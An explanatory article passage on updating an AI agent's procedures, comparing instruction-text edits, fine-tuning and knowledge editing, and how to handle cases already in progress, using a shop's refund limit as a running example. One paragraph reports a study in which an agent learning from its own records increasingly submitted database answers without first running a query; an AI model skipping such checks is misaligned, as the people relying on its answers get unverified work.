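In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's standing instructions that told the model to keep its final responses to 100 words or fewer unless a task needed more detail. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. After users complained about quality, the company removed instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed that this line reduced performance by 3%. It withdrew the line four days after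 release. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to these instructions, and says it will introduce riskier changes gradually.

A team without such resources can still have someone read the edit alongside the tests. Yi and colleagues asked 18 graduate students in software engineering to judge whether edits were safe. The students were right 54.8% of the time when they saw only the changed text. When they also saw the tests, they were right 84.6% of the time and took about a third less time. Anthropic provides a command that checks instruction files and skills for outdated or conflicting instructions, which might find the shop's forgotten example.

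Tests for individual skills work less well when several skills change together. Yi and colleagues also checked the combined changes, but the share of resulting faults they caught still fell from 71% to 52% for groups of five skills. If the shop revises its refund, voucher and complaints skills in the same week, it should also test a case that passes through all three.

### Changing the weights instead

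A team with access to a model's weights could try to train the new rule into the model. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples of the desired behaviour. It can change all the weights, or it can use LoRA, a method that uses fewer computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. Knowledge editing calculates a targeted change to the weights so that the model gives a new answer about one fact.

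The main advantage of training rules into a model is that they no longer take up space in the context window. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents*, estimate that the policies companies put in a prompt run from about 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, while a typical question has 50 to 200. They trained a small model to follow complicated policies that were no longer in its prompt, which improved results by up to 79.4 percentage points over giving it the policy as text.

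However, this took three stages of training: on the policy text, on worked examples, and by trial and error. Before training, the small model got only 13% of answers right on the hardest set of text-only policies when given the written policy, while Claude Sonnet 4 got 90% right just by reading them. Training may therefore be worthwhile for a small, cheap model with a long and stable policy, but a shop that uses a leading model and changes its refund limit twice in a year has little reason to do it.

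Fine-tuning can also make a model forget. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) found that teaching a model new facts through full fine-tuning or LoRA damaged its performance on unrelated tests, while updating only a few memory slots did much less damage. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea with a very small model and a medical exam. The sparse method improved the exam score by 2.5 points and changed two measures of general ability by only about one point. Full fine-tuning and LoRA taught the model more but clearly altered its general abilities.

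Knowledge editing works badly when changes keep arriving, although it seems better suited to updating a single number such as a refund limit. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested models in realistic use after a series of separate edits. The best method got the edited facts right 40.5% of the time, and the others averaged 9.3%.

Ordinary tests can miss the damage that edits do to a model's other abilities. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, Anand (2026) used a cautious form of LoRA to make 1,000 edits to a model. The model's score on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, did not change. But when it had to answer questions about other facts from a mixture of correct, outdated and misleading documents, its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1%. An agent that works from a company's records needs this ability. In three of five combinations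 of model and method, the MMLU score fell to the level of guessing, even though the model still passed tests of the edited facts. All the models were small. Every question in the document test also came with conflicting evidence, so the loss would probably be smaller in everyday use.

Making all the changes at once avoids much of the trouble. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that models deteriorated over 10,000 successive edits, but that editing still worked when researchers applied all 10,000 at once. A team could collect its changes and apply them together to a clean copy of the model, but the agent would work from the old rules until then.

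| | Editing text | Fine-tuning | Knowledge editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the change takes effect | Usually at the next session | After training and testing | After calculation and testing |
| Typical side effects | Contradictions with other text | Loss of other abilities | Damage that builds up over many edits |
| How to undo it | Restore the old text | Return to saved weights, or remove the LoRA addition | Return to saved weights |

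In all three cases, a team can undo a change if it has kept the old version, but text makes it easier to undo one change among many. *SkillCycle* (2026) describes a system that retires a rule by switching it off and archiving its wording, so that the rule can be restored later. A team that goes back to last month's model weights also loses every other change made through training since then.

Training may still help with habits that text doesn't reliably produce. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) let a small model learn from its own attempts at 109 tasks in four environments. It succeeded in 28.8% of attempts without learning, 37.0% when reinforcement learning updated its weights, up to 49.4% with records of earlier attempts in its context window, and 51.6% with both.

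The records saved the agent from looking things up again, but they also led it to skip checks. On database tasks, it increasingly submitted an answer without first running a query. Adding reinforcement learning largely restored the habit of querying first. The study examined learning from experience rather than a rule change, but it suggests using training to teach an agent to check its work and text to supply current details such as the refund limit.

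### Cases already in progress

Even a perfect edit to a procedure doesn't settle which version applies to work that has already started. For example, an agent might offer a voucher on Tuesday to a customer who is owed $450. On Wednesday, the limit on refunds the agent can pay without approval drops to $300, and on Thursday the customer declines the voucher. The agent should pay the refund under the old rule but ask the refunds lead under the new one.

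Business process researchers studied this problem before language models existed. To move a case from an old process to a new one, they look for a state in the new process that is equivalent to the one the case has reached. *A History Equivalence Algorithm for Dynamic Process Migration* (2024) uses the steps already taken to find this state. Tuesday's case can move because "order checked, voucher offered, nothing paid" is also a normal state under the new rule. If the agent had already paid the $450 and only had to send the confirmation email, the case would have no equivalent state, because the new process requires approval before payment. It should then finish under the old rule.

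Some cases already under way can continue under the old procedure and move to the new one later. *A Structural Approach to Dynamic Migration in Petri Net Models* (2020) gives the example of a company that changes a three-month training programme while trainees are taking it. Trainees in the altered part, called the change region, continue under the old plan and switch to the new one as soon as they leave that part.

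Temporal, a company whose software runs long business processes, offers similar choices. A process can be "pinned" to the version on which it started, or it can move to a new version automatically. Temporal's *Worker Versioning* recommends a choice mainly by how long the work lasts:

| Process | Typical duration | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Processing an order | Minutes | Finish on the starting version |
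| Billing a subscription | Days | Move to the new version automatically |
| AI agent or chatbot | Weeks | Keep the version until a natural break, then move |
| Compliance audit | Months | Move automatically, with extra code to keep old work compatible |

An agent's natural break comes when a long process closes its history and continues as a new run. Temporal's *Upgrade on Continue-as-New* explains that the process can change version then without extra code.

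Duration is a sensible guide for changes to software, but with a team's rules, the reason for the change also matters. The shop lowered its limit to stop fraud, so it will want the new limit to apply to every payment not yet made, including Thursday's. If it had changed the voucher's value instead, it would probably honour the offer it made on Tuesday. Software can't infer this from the old and new versions of a rule, so the announcement has to cover open cases, as the message ending the voucher campaign did.

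The agent then has to receive the new version. Claude Code watches its skill folders for changes during a session, but according to *mental model*, an unofficial guide, the text of a skill that the model has already opened stays in the conversation, and the model doesn't reread the file. If so, an agent that opened the refund skill on Tuesday and continues the same session on Thursday still has the old $500 figure in its context window. As with a change of goal, starting a new session avoids the problem, provided that the agent gets a summary of the case.

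Actions the agent has already started can also take effect after a procedure changes. In *Serving a Revisable World*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a user replaces an agent's plan while the model is still producing text. In 18 trials, ordinary server software still output 170 tokens from abandoned plans after the replacement. Their own system follows the rule "revoke first, preserve second". It immediately withdraws the old plan's permission to produce any effect, then saves whatever work the new plan can use. The shop could likewise first set the payment software to block unapproved refunds above $300, then update the skill and let the agent keep the order details it had already looked up.

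Versions also make it easier to limit the harm from a bad edit. Temporal's software can send a small share of new cases to a new version and the rest to the old one, then send all new cases to the old version if something goes wrong. Had the shop's edit lowered its courier claims to $300, a gradual rollout like this would have limited the error to a few parcels. However, Temporal's *Recover pinned Workflows after a bad rollout* warns that cases already pinned to the bad version continue to run on it until somebody moves them. Restoring an old skill also can't reverse what an agent has already done with the new one. The shop therefore needs a record of which version handled each case, so it can find the parcels it claimed too little for and ask the courier for the other $200.
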